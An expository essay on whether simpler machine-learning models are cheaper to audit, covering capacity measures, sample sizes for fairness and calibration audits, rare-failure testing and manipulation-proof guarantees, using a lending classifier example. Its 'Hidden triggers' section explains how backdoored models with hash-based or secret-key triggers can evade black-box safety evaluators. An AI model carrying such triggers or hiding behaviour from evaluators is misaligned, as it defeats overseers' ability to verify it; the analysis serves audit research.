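# Does a Simpler Model Cost Less to Verify?

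## Kinds of simplicity, kinds of cost and kinds of guarantee

Auditing a machine-learning model means finding out whether it behaves acceptably, usually on behalf of people who did not build it. A regulator may audit the program a bank uses to decide on loans, and a hospital may audit a program that flags patients at high risk. Every audit takes test inputs, computing time and people's working hours. One common piece of advice for reducing what an audit takes is to use simple models in the first place. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, recommends models such as logistic regression and simple decision trees as the first choice where transparency is a condition of safety, because a person can inspect their logic directly. The guide also warns that such models often miss complicated interactions between variables, so choosing one can have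 a capability cost, which is the performance lost, or the extra computation needed, because a model had to take a simpler form.

The claim that simple models are easier to check can mean that an auditor needs fewer test inputs, that a computer can prove something about the model in less time, or that a person can read the model and see what it does. These claims rest on different meanings of "simple", and a model can be simple in one sense and very complicated in another. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, found no principled definition behind the popular statement that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks. They proposed calling one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs less time to answer certain questions about its members, but they did not claim this was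 the right definition.

### A lending classifier and its auditor

Suppose a lending company uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It takes 20 features of an applicant (income, debts, years in the current job and so on) and outputs "approve" or "refuse". The applicants fall into two groups, A and B, for instance men and women, and a regulator wants to know whether the classifier favours one group. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies the problem in this form.

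The fact about a model's behaviour that an audit estimates or proves is the property. Here it is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the two groups' approval rates. For a classifier *h*,

gap(*h*) = P(*h* approves | group A) − P(*h* approves | group B).

If the classifier approves 62% of group A and 50% of group B, the gap is 0.12. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that auditing research uses this measure a great deal, partly because it needs no record of who would have repaid. It is only one notion of fairness, and it doesn't exactly match the legal ones. The "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Approval rates of 62% and 50% just pass that test, while rates of 12% and 6% fail it badly,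 even though their gap is only 0.06.

How much the regulator can learn depends on the access the company gives it. With black-box access, the regulator submits real or invented applications and sees the resulting decisions. With white-box access, it can inspect the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and intermediate calculations, and can train the model further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) places degrees of grey-box access between the two. It also adds a separate category, outside-the-box access, for information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as source code, documentation and training data. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still uses the black-box, white-box and outside-the-box categories.

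Yan and Zhang's regulator has black-box access and also knows the hypothesis class, which is the set of models to which the audited model must belong, such as all linear classifiers on the 20 features. The regulator can't learn the class from queries alone. In Godinot and colleagues' version of the set-up, the company declares it before the audit begins.

### Low capacity

Low capacity is the kind of simplicity that matters most in the theory of auditing. The capacity of a hypothesis class reflects how many different ways its members can label a set of inputs. If the class contains few possibilities, each answer from the model rules out a large share of them.

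The oldest measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a class might consist of rules that approve everyone whose income is above some cut-off. This class can label a single applicant both ways, because a low cut-off approves her and a high one refuses her. It cannot label two applicants with different incomes in all four ways, because no cut-off approves the poorer and refuses the richer, so its VC dimension is 1. Rules that approve everyone whose income lies inside some interval can label two such applicants in all four ways. They cannot label three in every way, because no interval contains the lowest and highest incomes but leaves out the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

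With two features, say income and debt, each applicant is a point in a plane, and a linear classifier is a straight line with approvals on one side. A line can split three points in all eight ways, provided that they don't lie in a row. No set of four points can be split in every way. If one point lies within the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. Otherwise the four are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. So the VC dimension is 3. In general it is one more than the number of features, which gives 21 for linear classifiers on the lender's 20 features.

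Rademacher complexity asks a softer question: how well can the class fit labels that mean nothing? Take *m* applicants and toss a coin for each, writing σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then search the class *H* for the model whose decisions *h*(*x*ᵢ), also written as +1 or −1, agree best with the coins. Averaged over all the ways in which the coins can fall, the score is

R(*H*) = (1/*m*) · E[ max over *h* in *H* of Σ σᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ) ].

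A class scores 1 if it can match every pattern of coins, and 0 if it contains only one model, since that model agrees with a random coin half the time. With two applicants, the income cut-offs match three of the four patterns perfectly. On the fourth they match only one of the two coins, which scores 0, so their average score is 0.75.

Unlike the VC dimension, this number depends on the data. Godinot and colleagues estimated it for linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees (sets of many small trees whose outputs are added) on three datasets. Tree-based models reached the maximum of 1 on students' exam results and on census income data. No class exceeded 0.2 on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. Nobody can calculate the exact value for large neural networks, because the formula requires finding the best model in the whole class, as *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying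 Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes. The value is probably close to 1 for many of them, because networks learned randomly assigned labels for their training data perfectly in the experiments of *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016).

### Small size, restricted structure and readability

The most obvious kind of simplicity is small size, measured by the number of parameters in a network, nodes in a tree, or bits in the model's file.

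A structural restriction limits the form of the model or how its output may respond to its input. It may require the model to be a single tree or a weighted sum of its features. It may require the model to be monotone, so that raising an applicant's income can never turn an approval into a refusal. Or it may require bounded sensitivity, so that a small change in the input can change the model's score only by a limited amount.

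Readability is about whether people can understand a model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes a demanding version, simulatability, which requires that a person can reasonably inspect the whole model at once and calculate its output for a given input. Weaker versions require only that each component make sense by itself, or that the procedure from input to output be open to scrutiny.

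In everyday cases these kinds of simplicity occur together. A linear rule on three features has low capacity, a small size and a restricted form, and anyone can read it. That is probably why the intuition feels like a single claim. Only more unusual models have some of these kinds of simplicity without the others.

Start with a very large decision tree. Suppose that all 20 of the lender's features are yes-or-no questions, and that the tree asks all 20 along every path before it reaches a decision. It then has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, one for every possible applicant. As Cesa-Bianchi notes in *Risk analysis for tree predictors* (2026), a tree of this type with N nodes has (N + 1)/2 leaves, so the tree has 2,097,151 nodes in all. A refused applicant who wants to know why can follow her own path in 20 steps, and no step is harder than answering yes or no. But since every possible applicant has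 a separate leaf, trees of this size can produce every labelling there is, and their VC dimension is 1,048,576, against 21 for the linear classifiers. The tree is readable one path at a time and has the highest capacity that 20 such features allow. (Nobody could read the whole of it, which is why *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of the trees that it counts as simulatable.)

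The label "decision tree" alone therefore implies nothing definite about capacity. *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features* (2022) shows that the VC dimension of trees with N internal nodes on ℓ real-valued features grows at most in proportion to N log(Nℓ). Godinot and colleagues accordingly treat each choice of settings as a separate class, with maximum depths from 2 to 128 for single trees.

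Conversely, a network can be tiny and still opaque. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, published *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks, as a challenge to people who try to explain how neural networks work. One of them reads ten numbers in turn and outputs the position of the second largest, with 95.3% accuracy. It has 16 internal units and 432 parameters, which would fit on a sheet of paper. ARC's researchers could describe roughly what a handful of the units do; one, for instance, tracks the largest number so far. Most of the other units have denser connections, and the researchers could not use what they knew to explain adequately why the network is right as often as it is. The largest of these networks that they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters and handles three numbers.

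ARC's standard is strict because understanding must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its parameters, not from trials. A person with a calculator could work through any single input to the 432-parameter network in about 2,900 multiplications. That would be reading in the same sense as following one path through the enormous tree, and would give little idea of what the network does with the next input.

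Having few parameters doesn't guarantee low capacity either. Rules that approve an applicant with income *x* whenever sin(θ*x*) is positive have only one parameter, θ, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a large enough θ makes the curve oscillate fast enough to fit any labels on suitably placed points. This requires unlimited precision in θ. Size measured in bits does limit capacity, because *b* bits can encode at most 2^*b* different models, and a class with that many members has a VC dimension of at most *b*.

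Similarly, a model with a restricted structure can still have high capacity. If the lender's classifier must be monotone in all 20 yes-or-no features, we know without checking that changing a "no" to a "yes" never hurts an applicant. Yet the classifier can still label the 184,756 possible applicants with exactly ten "yes" answers in any way, because none of them is at least as good as another on every feature. A model with a simple structure can also be hard to read. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) grants that the workings of linear models are transparent, but points out that nobody can hold one with thousands of features in mind and simulate it.

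### Capacity belongs to a class

Capacity describes a class of models, while size, structure and readability describe a particular model. A single classifier, however intricate, labels any set of inputs in exactly one way, so a class with one member has VC dimension 0. A "high-capacity model" usually means a model from a high-capacity class, and the class that matters to an auditor is the one the auditor can rely on.

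Suppose the lender's classifier approves everyone with an income above 30,000. A regulator who knows that it is an income cut-off submits two applications, sees a refusal at 29,000 and an approval at 31,000, and now knows the outcome for everyone outside that band. Another regulator knows only that the classifier is a decision tree of unlimited size. For this regulator, the same two answers settle only those two applications, because any treatment of the other applicants is consistent with some tree that gives both answers. The regulator can't exclude these trees, even though the lender's actual model is the simple cut-off. Godinot and colleagues point out more generally that an auditor who doesn't know the model's class is in the same position as one who faces the class of all possible functions. A simple function from a rich class is therefore no easier for a black-box auditor to verify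 unless the auditor has grounds for knowing that it is simple, and establishing that a model belongs to a simple class may itself take work.

### What an audit costs

Yan and Zhang count two costs, queries and computing time. The query complexity of an audit is the number of inputs that the auditor must submit to the model to reach a stated guarantee. When the auditor draws those inputs at random instead of choosing them, this number is also the sample complexity. Yan and Zhang assume that the regulator already knows what the population of applicants looks like, and they don't count the unlabelled applications it examines. Reducing the number of queries can increase computing time, because an auditor may have to compute for a long time to find the few most informative queries.

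A regulator who has a classifier's parameters doesn't need to send it queries, but computing time still matters. The regulator might fix ten of an applicant's 20 yes-or-no answers and ask whether the classifier gives the same decision however the other ten turn out. Checking every case takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 evaluations, which a computer can do quickly. With 60 answers left open, it would take more than a billion billion. Barceló and colleagues define interpretability in terms of questions like this. They compare how the work grows as the model and its inputs get larger, and whether the form of the model allows a shortcut.

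Human time, part of which is spent reading the model, is the hardest cost to put in a formula. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) gives the example of a boosted model with 200 trees, each four questions deep. A clinician who wants to verify why the model flagged a patient has to reconstruct paths across many of the trees. Following the paths through all 200 trees takes up to 800 comparisons, compared with 20 for the million-leaf tree, and the clinician must then add up 200 partial scores.

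The rest is the work of people around the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, sets out four levels of assurance and loosely estimates what they would cost. The lowest level, an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months and done mostly through black-box access, might cost perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. The next, with some access to the model's internals and months of work, might cost $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. These are guesses, made "with very high uncertainty", and they cover the company's practices as well as its models. But at that scale, the price of an extra thousand queries may hardly matter.

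### What an audit can promise

The effort an audit requires is hard to judge without knowing what the audit guarantees. The weakest guarantee concerns an average. For example, the regulator reports a parity gap of 0.12 and guarantees, with 95% probability, that the true gap is within 0.02 of that figure. Yan and Zhang call this direct estimation accuracy. The permitted error, here 0.02, is usually written ε.

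Such an estimate can be sound even if the model fails badly in rare cases. Suppose a fault makes the classifier refuse every application with a certain odd combination of entries, which one applicant in 50,000 submits. If the two groups are equally large, the fault shifts the parity gap by at most 0.00004, far below what the regulator set out to detect. To rule out such a fault, the regulator needs a bound on rare failures, such as a guarantee that the classifier goes wrong for no more than one applicant in 100,000. Casper and colleagues list anomalous failures among the problems that are difficult to find through black-box access, since the auditor sees one only by trying an input that triggers it.

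Formal verification goes further, using a computer to prove that a property holds for every input in a specified set, including inputs that no real applicant will ever submit. One property it could check is that raising an applicant's income never turns an approval into a refusal. This statement has no error margin, and its truth doesn't depend on who applies. By contrast, the same classifier can have a parity gap of zero in one town and a large one in another, so even an exact calculation of the gap holds only for a stated population.

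All of these guarantees apply only to the audited model, which the company may replace the next day. Yan and Zhang therefore define manipulation-proofness, a guarantee that survives a later change. The company may switch to any other model in the declared class that gives the same answers to the audit's queries, and the regulator's estimate must still be within ε of the new model's gap. The regulator can catch a company that breaks the condition on repeated answers by submitting the old queries again.

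## Testing on random inputs: what sets the sample size

The regulator in the lending example could ignore how the classifier works and instead draw applicants at random from each group, submit their applications and count the approvals. The number of applicants it needs depends on how precise and how certain the answer has to be, and is the same for a linear rule on 20 features as for the tree with a million leaves.

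### One model and one average

The classifier approves some share μ of group A, which the regulator doesn't know. Each randomly drawn member of the group produces a 1 (approved) or a 0 (refused), and the chance of a 1 is μ every time, so the results behave like tosses of a biased coin. After *m* tosses the observed share is usually close to μ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often it is off by more than some margin *t*:

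P(|observed share − μ| > *t*) ≤ 2·exp(−2*mt*²).

To keep the chance of a miss below η, the regulator sets the right-hand side equal to η and solves for *m*:

*m* = ln(2/η) / (2*t*²).

The parity gap is the difference between two such shares. If the estimate of each share is within 0.005 of the truth, the estimated gap is within 0.01. To be 95% sure of both shares, the regulator can allow a 2.5% chance of a larger error in each group. This requires ln(80)/(2 × 0.005²), or about 88,000 queries per group and 175,000 in all. For a gap within 0.02, about 22,000 per group is enough. Halving the permitted error ε quadruples the sample, because the typical error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

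These figures are conservative. Applying the inequality directly to the difference between the two shares reduces 88,000 to about 37,000. The usual normal approximation, for approval rates near 62% and 50%, reduces it to about 19,000. But in all three calculations the sample size grows as 1/ε², and there is no term for the model's size, capacity or structure, because the calculations use only its outputs, recorded as ones and zeros.

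This holds only if the lender fixed the classifier before the regulator drew the sample. A lender who saw the sample first could build a tree that treats those 175,000 applicants even-handedly and everyone else however the lender likes.

### Rare failures

Now suppose that the regulator wants to exclude a fault that affects a share *p* of applicants. If the classifier has such a fault, the probability that *m* random tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*m*, which is at most e^(−*pm*). To push this below η, the regulator needs

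*m* = ln(1/η) / *p*

trials without a single failure. At 95% confidence ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3, so excluding a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. (Using Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the rate to within one in a million would take 1.8 trillion.) The discount is available only if nothing goes wrong. One observed failure ends the argument, and after a repair the count starts again.

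Three million queries may take little time to run, since a classifier that answers in a millisecond gets through them in 50 minutes. Recognising a failure is harder. In the 175,000 queries of the parity audit, the one-in-50,000 fault from the previous section would turn up three or four times on average, and each time it would look like an ordinary refusal.

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same calculation decades ago, with much smaller values of *p*. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

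Testing can't confirm anything close to that figure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

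Testing takes less time for systems that receive inputs rarely, if the tester can run the inputs quickly. Flight computers handle ten or more inputs a second. For a system that handles one a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, Butler and Finelli's figure falls to 1.32 years, and for one input a month, to 16 days. A lending classifier is closer to these slow systems than to a flight computer. But Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether an answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

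Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the black-box limit. One is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, this required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Another is to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly takes as long as testing the whole system. Knowing a system's structure therefore shortens the test only if some assumption about the parts holds, and here no feasible test could confirm the assumption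 of independence.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking what a tester should believe after *t*₀ hours without a failure. They calculated that, for a tester who starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance of the system surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The system therefore has a 50:50 chance of surviving another *t*₀ hours, so a median life of a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. A tester who wants to claim a median of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have believed it beforehand.

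A simple design can shorten a test only if it gives the tester good grounds for confidence in the system before the test starts. Littlewood and Strigini list simple design among the legitimate reasons for such confidence, because it avoids errors that come from complexity, but they are cautious about how much confidence it can justify. If *n* earlier projects of the same kind all succeeded, they estimate the probability that the next one will succeed as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes, the chance of failure is still 4.5%, far above 10⁻⁹.

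Industry standards haven't resolved the difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Hidden triggers

All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) examines what happens when they don't. One example is a self-driving car that was tested with little snow and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. In the mathematical version, an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on a set of trigger inputs. Triggers make up a share *p* of the test inputs and a larger share *q* of the inputs in use.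 *L* is the extra harm per triggered input, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose that an evaluator draws *m* random test inputs and then estimates the average harm in use. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the expected error is at least

(*qL*/4) · (1 − *p*)^*m*.

A sample of *m* test inputs contains no trigger with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. The two models then give identical answers on the sample, so any number the evaluator reports is off by at least *qL*/2 for one of them. If one input in a million is a trigger in testing (*p*) and one in ten in use (*q*), and *L* is 1, the expected error after 100,000 tests can still be 0.023 or more.

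This argument needs only two models. A class containing just those two has a VC dimension of 1, the lowest possible for any class with more than one member, so random testing can miss the difference even in a class this simple. An evaluator who knew the two candidates and could choose the inputs would need only one trigger to tell them apart.

Srivastava's next theorem is about evaluators who do choose their inputs, each in the light of the earlier answers. To defeat them, the unsafe model needs triggers without any pattern. Srivastava uses a hash function, which assigns every input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and makes an input a trigger if its number is below *p*. The hash function comes from a family in which the numbers for any *m* inputs are independent of each other. Earlier answers are then no guide to where the triggers are, and *m* queries find one with probability at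 most *mp*, however cleverly the evaluator picks them. The worst-case expected error is at least

(*pL*/4) · (1 − *mp*).

This bound is much weaker than it may look, because it starts with *p* where the bound for random testing starts with *q*. The hash scatters triggers evenly over all inputs, so on average they are as rare in use as in testing. If *p* is one in a million, the guaranteed error is at most 0.00000025. A separate theorem, based on cryptography, is needed for triggers that are common in use but that evaluators still can't find. In that theorem, someone on the deployment side holds a secret key for making trigger inputs, and the evaluator can't compute the function that defines them.

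The bound also requires a rich class of models. Since the hash values of any *m* inputs are independent, every pattern of triggers and non-triggers on those inputs occurs for some member of the family, so the class has a VC dimension of at least *m*. Defeating 1,000 chosen queries in this way therefore takes a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 or more. Linear classifiers on 20 features have a VC dimension of 21, which is too low for this construction. The theorem thus gives no reason to think that chosen queries will fail on a low-capacity class. Srivastava also grants that these are worst-case constructions, which don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers.

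White-box access appears to remove the problem. Here the evaluator has a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal state and flags triggered inputs. Its quality γ is the share of triggered inputs that it flags, plus the share of other inputs that it leaves alone, minus 1. According to Srivastava, estimating the harm in use to within *r*, with probability 1 − η, takes no more than

18 · ln(12/η) / (γ²*r*²)

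inputs from testing and as many from use. There is no *p* in this formula, so rare triggers seem to cost nothing extra.

But this evaluator may draw inputs from actual use, which the black-box evaluators may not. By this formula, a perfect probe needs about 990,000 such inputs for *r* = 0.01 and 95% confidence. A black-box evaluator with the same inputs and some way to score the model's answers could average the scores, and would need only about 18,400 inputs by Hoeffding's inequality. Most of the advantage therefore comes from access to inputs from actual use rather than access to the model's internals. A probe would still be useful if scoring answers from actual use were impractical, but the proof has a gap in that case. It estimates the harm per triggered input from the test data, then treats that average as if it were taken over all the test inputs. When triggers are rare, few or none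 of the test inputs are triggered, so the required sample size should again depend on *p*. This argument does not cover methods that estimate the probability of a rare failure from the model's parameters.

### Checking many groups at once

An auditor who checks many things with the same data needs a larger random sample. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of why an auditor would need to check many groups. In a population where race and sex are balanced and independent, a classifier approves all black men and all white women and refuses everyone else. It approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the black applicants and half of the white ones, so it passes any audit that looks at race and sex separately, even though it refuses every black woman. The classifier is simple, a decision tree with four leaves, but a black-box auditor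 will miss the problem unless the list of groups includes the intersections of race and sex.

Kearns and colleagues score each group by multiplying its share of the population by the distance between its approval rate and the overall rate. In the example, Black women score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A classifier passes at level γ (here a tolerance, unrelated to probes) if no group in the chosen family scores above γ. Because the score is weighted by size, the auditor doesn't have to judge tiny groups, which no reasonable sample would cover.

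Extra groups are surprisingly cheap in samples. Suppose that the auditor estimates *k* averages from one sample and allows each a chance η/*k* of a miss. The total chance of any miss then stays below η, and Hoeffding's formula becomes

*m* = ln(2*k*/η) / (2*t*²),

where *k* appears only inside the logarithm. One average to within 0.01, at 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 observations. If there are ten protected attributes and every combination of them defines a group, there are 1,024 groups, and 1,024 averages take about 53,100. That is less than three times as many observations for a thousand times as many checks.

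Some families of groups are infinite, such as all the groups that a linear rule can pick out, and then the VC dimension of the family does the work of the logarithm. Kearns and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate every group's score to within ε is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

(VC dimension of the models + VC dimension of the groups) / ε².

The required sample size depends on the capacity of the models only because the theorem covers every model in a class at once. A developer who uses the sample to pick a model needs that guarantee, as does a regulator who suspects that the lender has seen the test data. They need far fewer samples for a class with a VC dimension of 21 than for one with a VC dimension of a million. An auditor with fresh data and one finished model can treat the class as having a single member, with VC dimension 0, so only the VC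 dimension of the groups matters. In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues used groups defined by linear rules on 18 protected attributes, a family with a VC dimension of 19.

The family can't include every possible group. Any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misclassifies, so an audit over all groups would fail every imperfect model.

### Calibration

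Many models output a probability instead of a decision. Such a model is calibrated if about 30% of the people it assigns a 30% risk of some problem turn out to have it, and likewise for other risk levels. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) measures miscalibration by how much someone who bases decisions on the predictions could gain by adjusting them first. The auditor has to specify which adjustments to consider, such as all those that keep the predictions in the same order.

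The number of samples an audit needs depends on which adjustments to the predictions it considers. Each adjustment yields a yes-or-no rule, "the adjusted prediction is at least one half", and *d* is the VC dimension of the set of these rules. Gopalan and colleagues prove that about *d* · log(1/ε)/ε² random samples are enough to measure the possible gain to within ε. They also prove that an auditor needs at least on the order of √*d* samples, even just to tell perfect calibration from a gain above 1/8. The auditor sees only predictions and outcomes, so these bounds hold whatever model made the predictions.

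The lower bound comes from the birthday paradox. Suppose a model outputs about *d*/2 different values, all equally often. In one case, each person's outcome is drawn separately, with the probability the model predicts. In the other, a single such draw for each predicted value sets the outcome of everyone with that prediction. An auditor can't tell the two cases apart until the same prediction appears twice, which takes about √*d* samples. It is not known whether the number of samples needed is closer to √*d* or to *d*.

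Adjustments that preserve order give *d* = 1, because each rule amounts to a single cut-off. For smooth adjustments, which change the output by no more than the change in the input, *d* is infinite and no finite sample is enough. A smooth function can move slightly above and below one half, and if these waves are small enough, it can produce any pattern of yes and no on any number of closely spaced points.

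Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group of a family simultaneously. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) bounds the number of samples needed to check a finished model for it. If the groups have VC dimension *d* and the model outputs at most *k* different values, about (*d* + *k*)/ε² samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and at least on the order of √*d*/ε² are necessary. With *d* = 20, going from 1,000 possible scores to ten cuts (*d* + *k*)/ε² by a factor of 34. A simpler model therefore needs fewer samples to test here, but only its output has to be simple. A huge neural network that rounds its scores to ten levels benefits as much as a linear formula that does so.

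### Enough data, too much computing

Even when a sample is large enough to reveal an unfair group, there may be no fast way to find that group. Kearns and colleagues show that searching a family of groups for an unfair one is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. Weak agnostic learning means finding a rule in a given family that predicts labels somewhat better than a coin toss, whenever the family contains such a rule. It does not assume that any rule is perfect.

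The connection comes from treating the classifier's decisions as the labels and the protected attributes as the inputs. Suppose the lender approves half of all applicants but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. The group's score is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Guessing "approved" for its members and "refused" for everyone else is right 62% of the time, so membership in a group with an unfair approval rate also helps predict the decisions. Conversely, when the overall approval rate is one half, any rule that predicts the decisions with 62% accuracy picks out a group for which either the group or its complement scores at least 0.06.

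Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm solves this learning problem in polynomial time for every population, even if the groups are defined by simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes or by linear rules. Auditing is therefore hard too. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that it is hard even to detect that some group is treated unfairly, without identifying the group. It also shows that auditing can be efficient in some cases where the data follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve, because efficient learning methods exist for those cases. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search for unfairly treated groups in a dataset on communities and crime. This worked well enough to audit and train classifiers on that dataset, but it was not guaranteed to find every violation.

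A simple model might occasionally make the search easier. If the lender's decisions followed a linear rule on the protected attributes alone, an auditor could recover the rule quickly, and the people it approves would be the favoured group. But lenders mostly use other information, such as income and debts, which Kearns and colleagues' auditor may never see. Even a simple rule based on that information can look random to an auditor who has only the protected attributes.

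For multicalibration, Okoroafor finds that a fast learning method doesn't guarantee a fast audit. The model may err upwards or downwards at each of the *k* scores, and the auditor has to find the worst combination of a group and a pattern of error directions. Trying every pattern takes 2^*k* searches over the groups, or 1,024 for ten scores and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Even approximating the error to within a small constant factor is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method would also solve many other problems that have no known fast solution. This is true even for some families of groups in which finding the best-fitting group takes only linear time. For those families, training a multicalibrated model is computationally easier than measuring the multicalibration error of someone else's. A stricter definition, which allows a different group for each score, needs only 2*k* searches, but the number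 of samples rises to about *kd*/ε².

An auditor who wants to do less random testing should therefore start with the specification. Checking ten named groups instead of 1,024 reduces the observations needed from 53,100 to about 30,000 and the computing to ten averages. Replacing the lender's million-leaf tree with a linear rule would change neither. But the classifier that refuses every black woman will pass if the ten groups are defined by race alone or sex alone.

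## Guarantees that must hold after the model changes

The sample sizes for random testing apply only to the model that answered the queries. Yan and Zhang define a stricter guarantee, manipulation-proofness, which also covers any replacement from the declared class that gives the same answers to the audited queries, even if its other answers differ.

Whether an audit's guarantee still holds after the model changes depends on the property diameter. This is the largest difference in parity gap between any two models in the version space, the set of models in the class that agree with every answer so far. If the diameter is at most 2ε, the regulator can report the midpoint between the smallest and largest possible gaps, which is within ε of the true gap for the current model and for any replacement in the version space.

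### Twenty-four queries or half a million

Yan and Zhang give an example in which a lasting guarantee takes far more work to obtain than an accurate estimate. Group B has a single possible applicant, whom every model in the class refuses. Group A has *n* possible applicants, all equally common, and the class contains a model for every possible combination of approvals and refusals among them. The gap is then the share of group A that the model approves, and the regulator wants to know it to within 0.25.

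For the current model, 24 random queries are enough at 90% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality, whether the group's size *n* is a thousand or a million. For the lasting guarantee, suppose the regulator has queried *s* different members of group A. A replacement model must repeat those *s* answers but can approve or refuse all of the other *n* − *s* applicants, so the diameter is (*n* − *s*)/*n*. The regulator must query half the group to bring this down to 0.5, which takes 500,000 queries if *n* is a million.

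### Classes that can fit any labelling

Godinot and colleagues prove a general version for two groups of any size. If the class can produce every labelling of a finite set of equally common inputs, then after any audit

diameter = 2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried).

A replacement has to repeat the audited answers, so those answers contribute the same amount to the gap of every model in the version space. The gap is largest if the replacement approves every unqueried member of group A and refuses every unqueried member of group B, and smallest if it does the reverse. Going from one extreme to the other changes group A's approval rate by the unqueried share of A, and group B's by the unqueried share of B, so the diameter is the sum of these two shares.

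The formula doesn't include the company's answers or the choice of applicants within a group. Any strategy, even one that uses earlier answers, therefore leaves the same diameter as a random sample with the same number of queries in each group. The only useful decision is how to divide the queries between the groups. Each additional query reduces the diameter by one divided by the size of its group, so a query in the smaller group reduces it more.

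For the lender's million-leaf tree, suppose the 1,048,576 possible applicants are equally common and split evenly between the groups. A guarantee to within 0.02 requires a diameter of 0.04, so the regulator has to query 98% of the applicants, or about 1,028,000. Estimating the current model's gap to the same accuracy takes about 44,000 random queries.

A class can be nearly as hard to audit as the class of all functions even if it cannot produce every labelling. Godinot and colleagues connect the problem to benign overfitting, in which a model fits its training data perfectly, errors included, and still predicts well on new data. Suppose an audit covers a tenth of each of two equally large groups. Suppose also that a class can match any set of audit answers while approving group A and refusing group B among the other applicants, or the reverse, with exceptions for 5% of those applicants.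 Its diameter is then at least 1.62, compared with 1.8 for the class of all functions.

### Between no capacity and full capacity

Godinot and colleagues study the cases in between using an artificial class they call dictionaries. A dictionary with memory *m* stores decisions for *m* applicants and refuses all others. It can approve any set of up to *m* applicants, so the VC dimension of the class is *m*.

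Their example has 1,000 possible applicants, 300 in group A and 700 in group B. If the audit has turned up *k* approvals, a replacement has *m*′ = *m* − *k* approvals left to hand out among the unqueried applicants. It raises the gap most by giving them to group A, and lowers it most by giving them to group B. The diameter is therefore

min(unqueried in A, *m*′)/300 + min(unqueried in B, *m*′)/700.

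Suppose the auditor queries 30 members of group A and 70 of group B, and the model refuses all of them:

| Memory *m* | Diameter before the audit | Diameter after 100 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| 300 | 1.429 | 1.329 |
| 500 | 1.714 | 1.614 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.8 |

With a memory of 730 or more, the diameter after this audit is 1.8 whatever the answers are, the same as for the class of all functions. Using all 100 queries on group A would reduce it only to 1.67.

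With a memory of 10, the diameter is small, but the audit did nothing to reduce it. A refusal uses up none of the memory, so it rules out none of the extreme replacements. Each approval the auditor finds reduces the diameter by 1/300 + 1/700, or about 0.005. Choosing queries can therefore help here if the auditor has some idea of whom the model approves.

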